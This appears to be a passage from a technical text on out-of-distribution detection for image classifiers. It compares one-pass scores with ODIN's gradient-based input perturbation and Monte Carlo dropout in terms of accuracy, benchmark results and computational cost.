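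Changing the score does not always improve detection when a classifier's outputs hold little information about unfamiliar inputs. Shah trained a ResNet-18 to recognise five conditions of apple leaves, including four diseases, and tested it on textures, cars and flowers. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 77.5% on textures, 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers. The energy score gave similar results, with 77.7%, 51.6% and 40.4% respectively. Fine-tuning the network to separate the energies of leaf pictures from those of 1,600 unrelated pictures raised all three figures above 93%. It lowered classification accuracy by about one point and required no extra passes. The study was small and covered only one dataset and one network design.

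### The standard for detectors with extra passes

To justify extra passes, a detector has to beat the best one-pass score, not just the softmax baseline, because a one-pass score may deliver the same improvement over the baseline with almost no extra computation. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, the score to beat is ASH, which reaches 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD pictures, or 82.16% and 96.05% if the developer can retrain with AugMix. On CIFAR-10, the best one-pass scores are nearest neighbours on near-OOD pictures, at 90.64%, and ViM on far-OOD pictures, at 93.48%. If the detector must also catch the classifier's own mistakes, the softmax baseline is the strongest one-pass competitor in the ImageNet-OOD tests.

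The comparison should use the same trained network and validation data for both detectors, since the best one-pass score changes with the architecture and the dataset. For example, a developer who compares a five-network ensemble only with ASH on CIFAR-10 would credit the ensemble with more than 12 points that the softmax baseline already provides. Extra passes have the most room to help on near-OOD inputs, where even the best one-pass result on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5 leaves about 18% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 4% for far-OOD inputs.

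## Input pre-processing: the cost and benefit of ODIN's gradient step

Like the post-hoc scores in the previous chapter, ODIN works with an already trained classifier, but it alters each picture slightly before scoring it. Liang and colleagues call this alteration input preprocessing, and it accounts for nearly all of ODIN's extra run time.

### The algorithm

ODIN has two settings, a temperature τ and a shift size ε. It processes a picture x in five steps:

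1. Run x through the network. The largest logit gives the predicted class, and the softmax at temperature τ gives a first score.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that score with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the log score changes with that value.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score.
4. Run the shifted picture x̃ through the network and compute its score at the same temperature.
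5. Accept x as ID if the second score reaches the threshold λ, and flag it otherwise.

With S_τ(x) for the softmax score at temperature τ, as in the previous chapter, the shifted picture is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\tau}(x)\big).$$

The detection score is S_τ(x̃). The sign function discards the magnitude of each gradient entry, so entries of 0.8, −0.1 and 2.5 produce shifts of +ε, −ε and +ε. The class label comes from the first pass, on the unaltered picture, so ODIN does not change classification accuracy.

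ODIN's shift is the reverse of an adversarial attack, which adds a small shift to an image to lower the correct class's score until the network misclassifies the image. ODIN raises the score of the class that the network already ranks first, so it needs no correct label. In one of their main experiments, Liang and colleagues used τ = 1000 and ε = 0.0012. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of ε is about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, which is too small to see.

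### The temperature

A temperature of 1,000 flattens the softmax so much that all ten CIFAR-10 classes receive probabilities close to 10%. The small differences that remain still rank the pictures. For large τ, the logarithm of the score is approximately

$$\log S_{\tau}(x) \approx -\log C + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{\tau} - \frac{v}{2\tau^2},$$

where z_max is the largest logit, z̄ is the average of all the logits and v is their variance. The first term is the same for every picture. The second rewards a large gap between the top logit and the average, and the third penalises logits that are widely spread.

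That penalty falls mostly on ID pictures. Liang and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, where the logit for "cat" is close to the one for "dog" but the logit for "truck" is far lower. In their OOD pictures, the logits below the largest tended to be closer together. Raising τ shrinks the penalty faster than the reward, so at high τ only the gap matters. In their experiments, detection improved as τ rose and levelled off above about 100.

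Temperature scaling takes almost no extra time, because it only adds one division per class to the softmax. Only the input shift requires the gradient and the second forward pass, so with ε = 0 ODIN runs a single forward pass and k stays at about 1.

### Why the shift should separate ID from OOD pictures

For a small ε, a first-order approximation gives the effect of the shift:

$$\log S_{\tau}(\tilde{x}) \approx \log S_{\tau}(x) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\tau}(x) \rVert_1.$$

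The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The entries add up without cancelling because every pixel value moves in the direction that raises the softmax score. Pictures with large gradients therefore gain more from the same shift.

Suppose an ID picture and an OOD picture both score 0.60, and their gradient sums are 200 and 50. With ε = 0.0012, the log scores rise by 0.24 and 0.06. The new scores are 0.76 and 0.64, so a threshold of 0.70 now separates the two pictures.

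The method only works if ID pictures have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues measured this on a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones. CIFAR-10 pictures had larger gradient sums than most of the OOD pictures, and this remained true on average when they compared pictures with equal softmax scores. Nothing in the algorithm guarantees this for other networks or datasets. On a network where OOD pictures have the larger gradients, the shift makes detection worse. A large ε also makes detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate.

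### How much computation the gradient needs

Consider a layer that turns n inputs into m outputs by multiplying the input vector a by a weight matrix W. The forward pass takes mn multiply-adds. The backward pass receives the gradient g of the log score with respect to the layer's outputs, and it can compute two things:

$$\text{gradient for the inputs} = W^{\top} g, \qquad \text{gradient for the weights} = g \, a^{\top}.$$

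For a fully connected layer with m inputs and n outputs, the forward pass takes mn multiply-adds. A full backward pass computes the gradients with respect to the layer's weights and its inputs, and each takes another mn multiply-adds. Convolutional layers follow the same pattern, so a full backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass.

Training needs the weight gradient to update each layer and the input gradient to continue backpropagation to the previous layer. ODIN doesn't update the weights, so it can skip their gradients.

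| Step | Cost in forward passes | Does ODIN use the result? |
|---|---|---|
| First forward pass | 1 | Yes |
| Gradients for layer inputs | About 1 | Yes |
| Gradients for weights | About 1 | No |
| Second forward pass | 1 | Yes |

An efficient implementation therefore has k ≈ 3, and one that also computes the weight gradients has k ≈ 4. The 300% overhead that *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports for ResNet-50 covers an extra forward pass and a full backward pass. Skipping the weight gradients would reduce the overhead from 4,907 billion to about 3,270 billion FLOPs per batch without changing any score.

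The unnecessary work is easy to overlook because PyTorch, the library that Liang and colleagues used, tracks gradients for a network's weights by default, and an ordinary backward call computes them all. To avoid the extra work, a developer has to switch off tracking for the weights or request only the input gradient.

ODIN can process images in batches. The program sums their log scores and runs one backward pass, which gives each image its own gradient as long as the network processes the images independently. A deployed network does so if its normalisation layers use fixed statistics. The first forward pass, the backward pass and the second forward pass must still run in sequence.

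### Memory and software

Computing the gradient also takes memory. In WRN-28-10, a 28-layer wide residual network often used in CIFAR experiments, the convolutions output about 2.3 million numbers per image, or 9.2 megabytes at four bytes each. Keeping them all for the gradient takes about 1.2 gigabytes for a batch of 128 images, roughly eight times the space of the network's weights. In an ordinary forward pass, the largest layer's output takes about 84 megabytes for the same batch.

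Skipping the weight gradients can save memory as well as arithmetic, because the layer's input a is needed to compute the weight gradient but not the input gradient. To compute the input gradient through a ReLU, the software only has to store one bit per value, recording whether it was positive. Standard software often keeps the full values anyway, so a developer may need custom code to get the full saving.

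Deployed classifiers often run in software that cannot compute gradients. Many inference programs support only a fixed list of forward operations, and some hardware stores the weights as small integers, which requires rounding steps that have no useful gradient. A developer can sometimes export the gradient calculation as ordinary operations, or keep a second copy of the classifier in a training library. Someone who reaches the classifier through a remote service that returns only probabilities can do neither, but can still use the softmax baseline.

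### Measured run times

*A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness* (Antonello and Garner, 2020) timed ODIN on a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) timed it on two much larger networks. Each paper compared ODIN with its own one-pass detector, which replaces the network's last layer. The softmax baseline should take about as long as these detectors, since only the last layer differs.

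| Network | Time for | One-pass detector | ODIN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | One picture | 0.44 ms | 2.58 ms | 5.9 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 128 pictures | 0.08 s | 0.19 s | 2.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | 128 pictures | 0.22 s | 0.61 s | 2.8 |

The ratio on the small network is about twice what the operation count predicts. Antonello and Garner expected ODIN to take at least three times as long and attribute the factor of six to their current implementation. A forward pass through this network takes about 5 million FLOPs, assuming filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Completing it in 0.44 milliseconds means running about 11 billion FLOPs per second, which is 0.1% of the peak rate of a GPU capable of 10 trillion. If they used a GPU, most of the time probably went to starting operations and recording the steps for the backward pass, and ODIN does more of both.

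On the larger networks, the ratio is below three, likely because both detectors share a fixed delay per batch, such as moving the images to the GPU. Subtracting a shared delay of 0.025 seconds leaves 0.055 and 0.165 seconds on the DenseNet, and 0.195 and 0.585 seconds on WRN-28-10, which is exactly 1 to 3 in both cases. The published times have only two decimals, so the fit may be partly luck, but it agrees with the efficient version of ODIN.

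The results from the larger networks are more relevant to a busy server. On WRN-28-10, ODIN processed about 210 pictures per second and the one-pass detector about 580. ODIN's relative slowdown may be larger on a device that handles single small pictures, but 2.58 milliseconds would still be short enough for many uses.

### Perturbing the input for a Mahalanobis detector

The 2018 detector that introduced the Mahalanobis score can use a similar shift. It computes the gradient of its own score, the negative distance to the nearest class mean, and moves the picture closer to that mean:

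$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x)\big).$$

The full version scores the features of several layers and combines the scores with a logistic regression. Each layer's score has its own gradient and therefore its own shifted picture, so the detector repeats the backward pass and the second forward pass for every layer it uses.

Techapanurak and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per batch for this detector on the DenseNet and 1.61 seconds on WRN-28-10. It took 8.4 and 7.3 times as long as the one-pass detector, respectively, and longer than five plain forward passes would take.

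The additional computation improved some results and worsened others. On the DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the perturbed Mahalanobis detector detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 95.1% for ODIN and 90.3% for the softmax baseline. On pictures of food, its AUROC was only 80.4%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN and 89.9% for the baseline. The Mahalanobis detector and ODIN were both tuned on samples of the OOD data, so poor tuning data cannot explain the result on food.

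### The original detection results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on CIFAR networks. Most of their OOD pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes, and from sets of indoor and outdoor scenes. They cropped or shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Network and ID data | OOD data | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, ODIN |
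|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.8 | 7.5 | 94.1 | 98.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 | 83.0 | 97.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2 | 44.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 23.4 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
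| DenseNet, 80 CIFAR-100 classes | Other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| WRN-28-10, 80 CIFAR-100 classes | Other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | 80.4 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 80.4 |

In the first row, the softmax baseline accepts 347 of every 1,000 OOD pictures and ODIN accepts 43. Tripling the computation would often be worthwhile if that improvement were typical, but the gain is much smaller on WRN-28-10 with the same data, even though ODIN used separate settings for each network.

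The last two rows come from the hardest test. Liang and colleagues trained each network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD data, so both groups had the same source, size and style. ODIN still accepted about 80% of the OOD pictures and improved AUROC by only 1.2 points. The largest gains therefore came from test pictures that differed from the training data in more than content.

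### Defects in the test pictures

Some of those differences were accidental. Techapanurak and colleagues found a two-pixel-wide black frame around the cropped pictures that Liang and colleagues had published and that many later papers reused. CIFAR pictures have no such frame, so a detector could react to the frame instead of the contents. Techapanurak and colleagues tested the cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures with and without the frame. The table gives the average AUROC of five training runs.

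| Network and ID data | Baseline, with frame | ODIN, with frame | Baseline, without frame | ODIN, without frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.7 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 88.5 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.5 | 91.7 | 80.9 | 87.1 |

Removing the frame lowers every figure. ODIN keeps most of its lead in three of the four rows, but on WRN-28-10 with CIFAR-10 the lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.4, well within the variation between training runs. The headline result of 4.3% overstates how well ODIN detects unfamiliar objects because it comes from framed pictures. However, the frame does not explain the whole improvement.

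Resized pictures have a related weakness, because shrinking a photograph without smoothing it first can leave jagged edges that a detector may pick up even when the objects look ordinary. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested older detectors and a new one-pass method on six OOD sets, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, and its results fit this concern.

| OOD data | Baseline AUROC | ODIN AUROC | Energy AUROC |
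|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes from LSUN, resized | 69.5 | 91.4 | 86.8 |
| Scenes from iSUN, resized | 68.2 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| Scenes from LSUN, cropped | 87.9 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| House numbers | 75.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| Scenes from Places | 74.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| Textures | 68.4 | 67.8 | 67.5 |

ODIN gains more than 20 points over the softmax baseline on the two resized sets, but only 3.6 on Places, which also shows scenes, and it does slightly worse than the baseline on textures. The averages over all six sets, 84.0% for ODIN and 74.0% for the baseline, therefore depend heavily on the two resized sets. The sets contain different photographs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of resizing. The energy score averages 83.3% and needs no extra pass.

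### The choice of settings

Liang and colleagues tuned τ and ε on held-out images from each OOD set. The original results table therefore compares ODIN, tuned on samples of the data it was meant to detect, with a softmax baseline that had nothing to tune. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning data appeared not to matter.

Techapanurak and colleagues found otherwise when they followed a stricter procedure, proposed by Shafaei and colleagues in 2019, in which a developer tunes a detector on one OOD set and tests it on all the others. The average AUROCs of ODIN and the perturbed Mahalanobis detector both varied with the tuning set. The best tuning set for the Mahalanobis detector depended on the OOD pictures it was tested on. Handwritten digits and printed letters worked best when those pictures were small greyscale photographs of clothes, while random noise or photographs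 of scenes worked best for Tiny ImageNet.

ODIN's results differed widely between two 2026 papers that both used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested it on plants and animals from iNaturalist. Hassan and colleagues followed the official procedures for choosing each method's settings and measured an AUROC of 92.3% for ODIN. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, which fixed ε at 0.002, reports 51.1%, barely better than chance. The softmax baseline differed far less, at 88.4% and 91.7%, so ODIN's settings are the most likely cause of the gap, although the trained weights or the test samples may also have differed.

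A developer who has no OOD data can tune ODIN's settings on substitute data. Hassan and colleagues tuned their method on ID images with added random noise, and the same could be done for ODIN. The result depends on how closely the noisy images resemble the real OOD inputs.

### Results on a common benchmark

In OpenOOD v1.5, which kept tuning images separate from test images, ODIN had a lower AUROC than the softmax baseline on all four near-OOD groups. It beat the baseline on three of the four far-OOD groups.

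On far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, ODIN reached 89.47%, about four points above the baseline. The energy score reached the same figure, maximum logit reached almost the same, and ASH was about six points higher. A developer could therefore have matched ODIN's gain over the baseline with k = 1 by computing a different score from the logits.

The similarity to maximum logit is not surprising, because at a high temperature the first forward pass already ranks pictures by the gap between the largest logit and the average, and the maximum logit score uses the largest logit directly. The shift would have to improve this ranking to justify its extra computation, and the benchmark shows no sign of that on ImageNet-1K.

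### The network's design

Hassan and colleagues compared detectors on six networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over five far-OOD sets. The last column shows the best of the other one-pass scores that they ran themselves. SCALE, one of these scores, resembles ASH but multiplies all of an image's activations by the same factor and removes none.

| Network | Baseline | ODIN | Energy | Best other one-pass score |
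|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.98 | 87.70 | 86.99 | 94.71 (SCALE) |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.72 | 87.39 | 87.50 | 92.73 (ASH-S) |
| MobileNet-v2 | 80.70 | 86.73 | 86.27 | 92.04 (SCALE) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 82.48 | 78.41 | 75.60 | 86.03 (ReAct) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 74.25 | 58.96 | 87.33 | 88.14 (SCALE) |
| Swin-B | 81.84 | 46.43 | 62.45 | 86.96 (nearest neighbours) |

ODIN improves on the softmax baseline by 4.7 to 6.0 points on the first three networks, which are older convolutional designs, but does worse than the baseline on the three newer ones. On Swin-B, a transformer, its AUROC is below 50%, which means that when it scores one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, it rates the unfamiliar one as more familiar more often than not.

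Hassan and colleagues observed that several other detectors also fail on the newer networks. They suggest that different normalisation layers and smoother replacements for the ReLU make ID and OOD features overlap more. That explanation concerns the features in general, not ODIN's gradient, and the energy detector does well on ConvNeXt-B despite the same changes. A developer can therefore infer little about how ODIN will perform on a transformer from a good result on ResNet-50.

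Even on the networks where ODIN helps, energy comes within 0.7 points of it and another one-pass score beats it by at least 5 points. The method that Hassan and colleagues propose, DAVIS, raises the figures further. ResNet-50 and similar networks average each feature over all positions in the picture just before the last layer. DAVIS adds a multiple of the standard deviation over those positions:

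$$h_{\text{DAVIS}}(x) = \mu(x) + \gamma \, \sigma(x).$$

The detector then applies an existing score to the new features. DAVIS reached 95.03% with SCALE on ResNet-50 and 91.59% with nearest neighbours on Swin-B. Both combinations run the network once.

In this study too, ODIN performed poorly on near-OOD images. With ResNet-50, it scored 71.8% on SSB-hard and 79.3% on NINCO, slightly below the softmax baseline's 72.1% and 79.9%.

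### Corrupted pictures

ODIN's best recent results are on corrupted images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* compares ODIN with other scores on clean images and under 15 kinds of strong corruption, applied to both ID and OOD images. The first two networks in the table use ImageNet as ID data, and the other three use CIFAR-100. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five OOD sets.

| Network | Baseline, clean | ODIN, clean | Energy, clean | Baseline, corrupted | ODIN, corrupted | Energy, corrupted |
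|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.42 | 73.21 | 89.61 | 61.70 | 86.54 | 60.83 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 86.94 | 81.86 | 85.52 | 72.81 | 80.01 | 76.15 |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 75.29 | 69.50 | 76.79 | 61.62 | 64.54 | 64.31 |
| ViT-Tiny | 79.79 | 71.22 | 84.83 | 57.03 | 60.52 | 61.20 |
| Swin-T | 84.31 | 63.65 | 89.80 | 63.39 | 63.63 | 68.35 |

ODIN does worse than the softmax baseline on clean pictures and better on corrupted ones for all five networks, although the improvement on Swin-T is negligible. With ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures, ODIN lowers FPR95 from 84.8% to 38.1%. The best one-pass score with fixed statistics, which combines nearest neighbours with the network's confidence, only lowers it to 78.1%.

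The result on ResNet-50 is also odd, because ODIN does much better on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. On iNaturalist, its AUROC rises from 51.1% to 92.2%. Corruption removes information from a picture, so it should normally make detection harder. The fixed ε of 0.002 may suit corrupted pictures but not clean ones. If so, better tuning would improve the clean results, and the measured gain from corruption would partly reflect a poor setting.

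DART offers similar accuracy with far less computation. It reached 87.4% on the corrupted ResNet-50 test, compared with ODIN's 86.5%. When every batch contained a mixture of all 15 corruptions, DART reached 92.7% and ODIN 92.2%, while the softmax baseline fell to 62.7%. But DART needs batches with enough OOD examples, whereas ODIN processes each picture separately. ODIN is therefore a candidate for a system that receives degraded pictures one at a time, if the developer has tested it on the same network and the same kinds of degradation.

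Such a system also needs a threshold suited to corrupted pictures. The FPR95 of 38.1% assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of corrupted ID pictures. If a developer sets the threshold on clean pictures, the detector may accept many more or many fewer pictures once the camera gets dirty.

### Removing the need for OOD tuning data

Generalized ODIN, from 2020, addresses the tuning problem. It changes the last part of the network so that each logit is a quotient,

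$$z_i(x) = \frac{a_i(x)}{b(x)},$$

where a_i(x) depends on the class and b(x) is a single number for the whole picture. The network learns both during ordinary training. The divisor acts as a temperature that varies from picture to picture, so the developer no longer has to choose τ. The detector uses the largest a_i(x) or the divisor as its score. To choose ε, the developer tries several values and keeps the one that gives held-out ID pictures the highest average score, which requires no OOD data.

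Unlike ODIN, Generalized ODIN is not a post-hoc method, because the developer must train a new version of the network. Its run-time cost is the same as ODIN's (k ≈ 3) if the detector uses the shift, and k ≈ 1 without it.

The detector that Techapanurak and colleagues developed at about the same time supports leaving out the gradient step. Their network also learns one scale per picture, but it replaces the ordinary logits with the cosine between the features and each class's weights. The detector uses the largest cosine as its score and has no settings to tune. On cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures without a frame, it reached 98.7% with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, compared with 96.7% for ODIN. With the CIFAR-100 version of WRN-28-10, it reached 95.9%, compared with 87.1% for ODIN.

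One of their control experiments kept the ordinary logits of WRN-28-10 and added only the learned scale. On resized Tiny ImageNet images, this raised the AUROC from 89.2% to 95.7% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 76.6% to 88.7% for the CIFAR-100 network. ODIN scored 90.6% and 86.3% on the same task. At least on these two networks, the learned scale, a single number per image, therefore raised AUROC more than ODIN's gradient and second forward pass together.

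The cosine version of WRN-28-10 classified 78.5% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly, slightly fewer than the standard network's 81.0%. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest using the cosine network only for detection and a standard network for classification. This would take one forward pass through each network, so k would be about 2, still less than ODIN's 3.

Changing the output layer does not always help. The detector that Antonello and Garner timed against ODIN replaces the softmax with a function based on Student's t-distribution, which gives less extreme probabilities far from the training data. It performed about as well as ODIN on a network for Japanese characters, but on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet it did worse than the softmax baseline when the OOD images were scenes.

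### Avoiding the second forward pass

The first-order approximation suggests a cheaper version of ODIN. The first forward pass gives log S_τ(x) and the backward pass gives the gradient, so a detector could estimate the score of the shifted picture as

$$\log S_{\tau}(x) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\tau}(x) \rVert_1$$

without running the network again. This reduces k from about 3 to about 2. The estimate is accurate only while ε is small enough for the log score to change almost linearly.

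Gradient Short-Circuit, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies a first-order approximation to the network's internal features instead of the pixels. The method looks for features through which a small change would most easily raise the confidence of the predicted class, and it suppresses them. It then estimates the new logits from the old ones. If h is the original feature vector and h′ is the edited one, the estimate is

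$$z(h') \approx z(h) + J \, (h' - h),$$

where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the features. The aim also differs from ODIN's. ODIN raises every picture's score in the hope that ID pictures gain more, while Gradient Short-Circuit tries to lower the confidence of OOD pictures and leave ID pictures mostly unchanged.

Stopping the gradient at the features saves more than the second forward pass. The backward pass only has to cover the layers between the features and the output. If those layers contain a fraction q of the network's arithmetic, a single input-type gradient through them adds about q, and

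$$k \approx 1 + q.$$

For features halfway through the network's arithmetic, k would be about 1.5. For the features just before the last layer of ResNet-50, q is about 0.0005, and the method would need almost the same compute as ReAct or ASH. The method also needs to store activations only from the chosen layer onward.

GradNorm, a detector from 2021, shows that some gradients need no backward pass at all. Hassan and colleagues describe its score as the sum of the absolute gradient entries of a divergence between the network's output and equal probabilities for all classes. For the weights of the last layer, that sum is a simple product:

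$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left| p_i - \frac{1}{C} \right|.$$

Both factors are available after one forward pass. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, GradNorm with ResNet-50 scored 87.1% on clean images, against 73.2% for ODIN, but only 76.4% on corrupted images, against 86.5% for ODIN. With RegNetY-16GF, GradNorm scored only 57.3% on clean images. A gradient that takes little compute can thus be as sensitive to the choice of network as one that takes more, so a developer has to test it just as carefully.

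## Monte Carlo dropout: repeated passes through one network

Unlike ODIN, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs no gradient. It makes T passes through the network, each with different units switched off, and uses the average and spread of the outputs to judge whether the input is familiar. The studies in this chapter use between 5 and 100 passes, so the method can take far more computation than ODIN. The extra computation depends on where in the network dropout begins.

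### Dropout in training

Dropout began as a training technique against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data instead of learning patterns that also hold for new inputs. At each training step, the software keeps each unit of a layer with probability ρ and sets its output to zero otherwise. Most implementations also divide the surviving outputs by ρ, which leaves the expected output unchanged:

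$$h'_j = \frac{m_j h_j}{\rho}, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } \rho \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the outputs (2, 1, 3, 4) and the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) give (4, 0, 0, 8). The next step uses a new mask, so the network cannot rely on any single unit.

Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so the network always gives the same output for the same input. MC dropout leaves it on, but only the dropout layers should stay in training mode. In PyTorch, switching the whole network to training mode also makes batch-normalisation layers use the statistics of the current batch, so a picture's score depends on the other pictures in its batch.

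### The Bayesian interpretation

A Bayesian prediction does not rely on one set of weights. It averages over every possible set W, weighted by the posterior, which is the probability of those weights given the training data D:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that dropout approximates it. Their argument has three steps:

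1. Replace the posterior with a simpler distribution Q(W), in which each column of a weight matrix randomly takes either its learned values or zero. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting its column to zero.
2. Bring Q as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is equivalent to minimising
$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log p(D \mid W)\big] + \text{KL}\big(Q(W) \,\Vert\, p(W)\big),$$
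where p(W) is the prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before seeing any data.
3. Estimate the first term with one random mask per training example, which gives the ordinary training loss with dropout. Approximate the second term by weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many developers already use.

If the argument holds, training a network with dropout and weight decay also fits Q. Each pass with dropout on then draws one set of weights from Q, and the average of T passes approximates the integral. The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, but many image classifiers have it only near the output or not at all.

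### From T passes to a score

Let p_t be the vector of class probabilities from pass t, with entries p_{t,i}. The mean prediction is

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,i}.$$

A detector can use the largest entry of the mean as its score. It can also use the predictive entropy, which is high when the mean prediction spreads its probability over several classes:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} \bar{p}_i \log \bar{p}_i.$$

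Neither score distinguishes passes that are all unsure from passes that are sure of different answers. Mutual information does, because it subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

Mutual information is zero when all passes agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Predictive entropy and mutual information are both high for unfamiliar inputs, so a detector reverses their sign before comparing them with its threshold.

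Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, makes three passes over each of two pictures. The table gives the probability of "cat" in each pass and the resulting scores, computed with natural logarithms.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Pass 2 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Pass 3 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Average entropy per pass | 0.611 | 0.160 |
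| Mutual information | 0 | 0.451 |

The mean and the predictive entropy are the same for both pictures. Picture A could be a blurry photograph of an animal that might be a cat or a dog. More training data would not settle the question, and researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric. For Picture B, the answer depends on which units are active, which suggests that the training data did not determine how the network should respond. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, and it is the kind that OOD inputs should cause.

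### Computation and the first dropout layer

If dropout acts from the first layer onwards, k = T. If it acts only later, the program can run the layers before it once, store their output and repeat only the rest. Let f be the share of the network's computation that comes after the first dropout layer. Then

$$k = (1 - f) + Tf.$$

With f = 0.1 and T = 20, k is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, about the same as for ODIN, instead of 20. The table gives k for other values. The last row is for ResNet-50 with dropout just before the final layer.

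| Share after first dropout layer (f) | T = 5 | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.0005 | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The position of the first dropout layer alone determines how much of the network each pass repeats, so a network with dropout in its second and last layers has to repeat nearly everything. Some systems also need the ordinary prediction with dropout off, for example to keep the class labels unchanged. They run the late layers once more, so k becomes 1 + Tf.

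To get this saving, the developer has to split the network at the first dropout layer, because a simple loop that calls the whole network T times recomputes the early layers each time.

### Time and memory

Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run concurrently and conclude that the running time stays the same as for ordinary dropout, but this is true only while the processor has idle capacity.

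The timings of WRN-28-10 in the previous chapter fit a fixed delay of 0.025 seconds per batch of 128 pictures, plus 0.195 seconds for each forward pass. As a rough estimate for a busy server, 20 complete passes would therefore take about 3.9 seconds per batch, and throughput would fall from about 580 pictures per second to 33. With f = 0.1, the 20 passes would take 0.59 seconds, or 217 pictures per second, which is close to the measured figure for ODIN.

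Running all T passes in one batch takes T times as much memory for activations as running them one at a time. In WRN-28-10, the largest layer's output takes 84 megabytes for a batch of 128 pictures, and 20 copies of each picture would raise that to 1.7 gigabytes. For a single picture, 20 copies take only 13 megabytes.

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) warn in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* that repeated inference may not be practical in real-time systems. This applies to networks with dropout throughout, especially on small devices with little spare capacity. The warning is too broad for networks with dropout only in the last layers, since a few extra runs of those layers take little time.

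### The number of passes

A mean over T random passes differs from the mean over infinitely many. If the score varies between passes with standard deviation s, the typical error of the average is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many passes. Suppose s is 0.1 and the long-run averages of an ID picture and an OOD picture differ by 0.05. The table gives the probability that sampling noise reverses their order, assuming normally distributed errors.

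| T | Typical error of each average | Probability of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.022 | 6% |
| 80 | 0.011 | 0.1% |

The first 15 additional passes remove most of the reversals, and the next 60 remove nearly all the rest. Pairs whose scores lie far apart need few passes. If two inputs have the same long-run average score, no value of T can distinguish them, because more passes only remove noise from the score.

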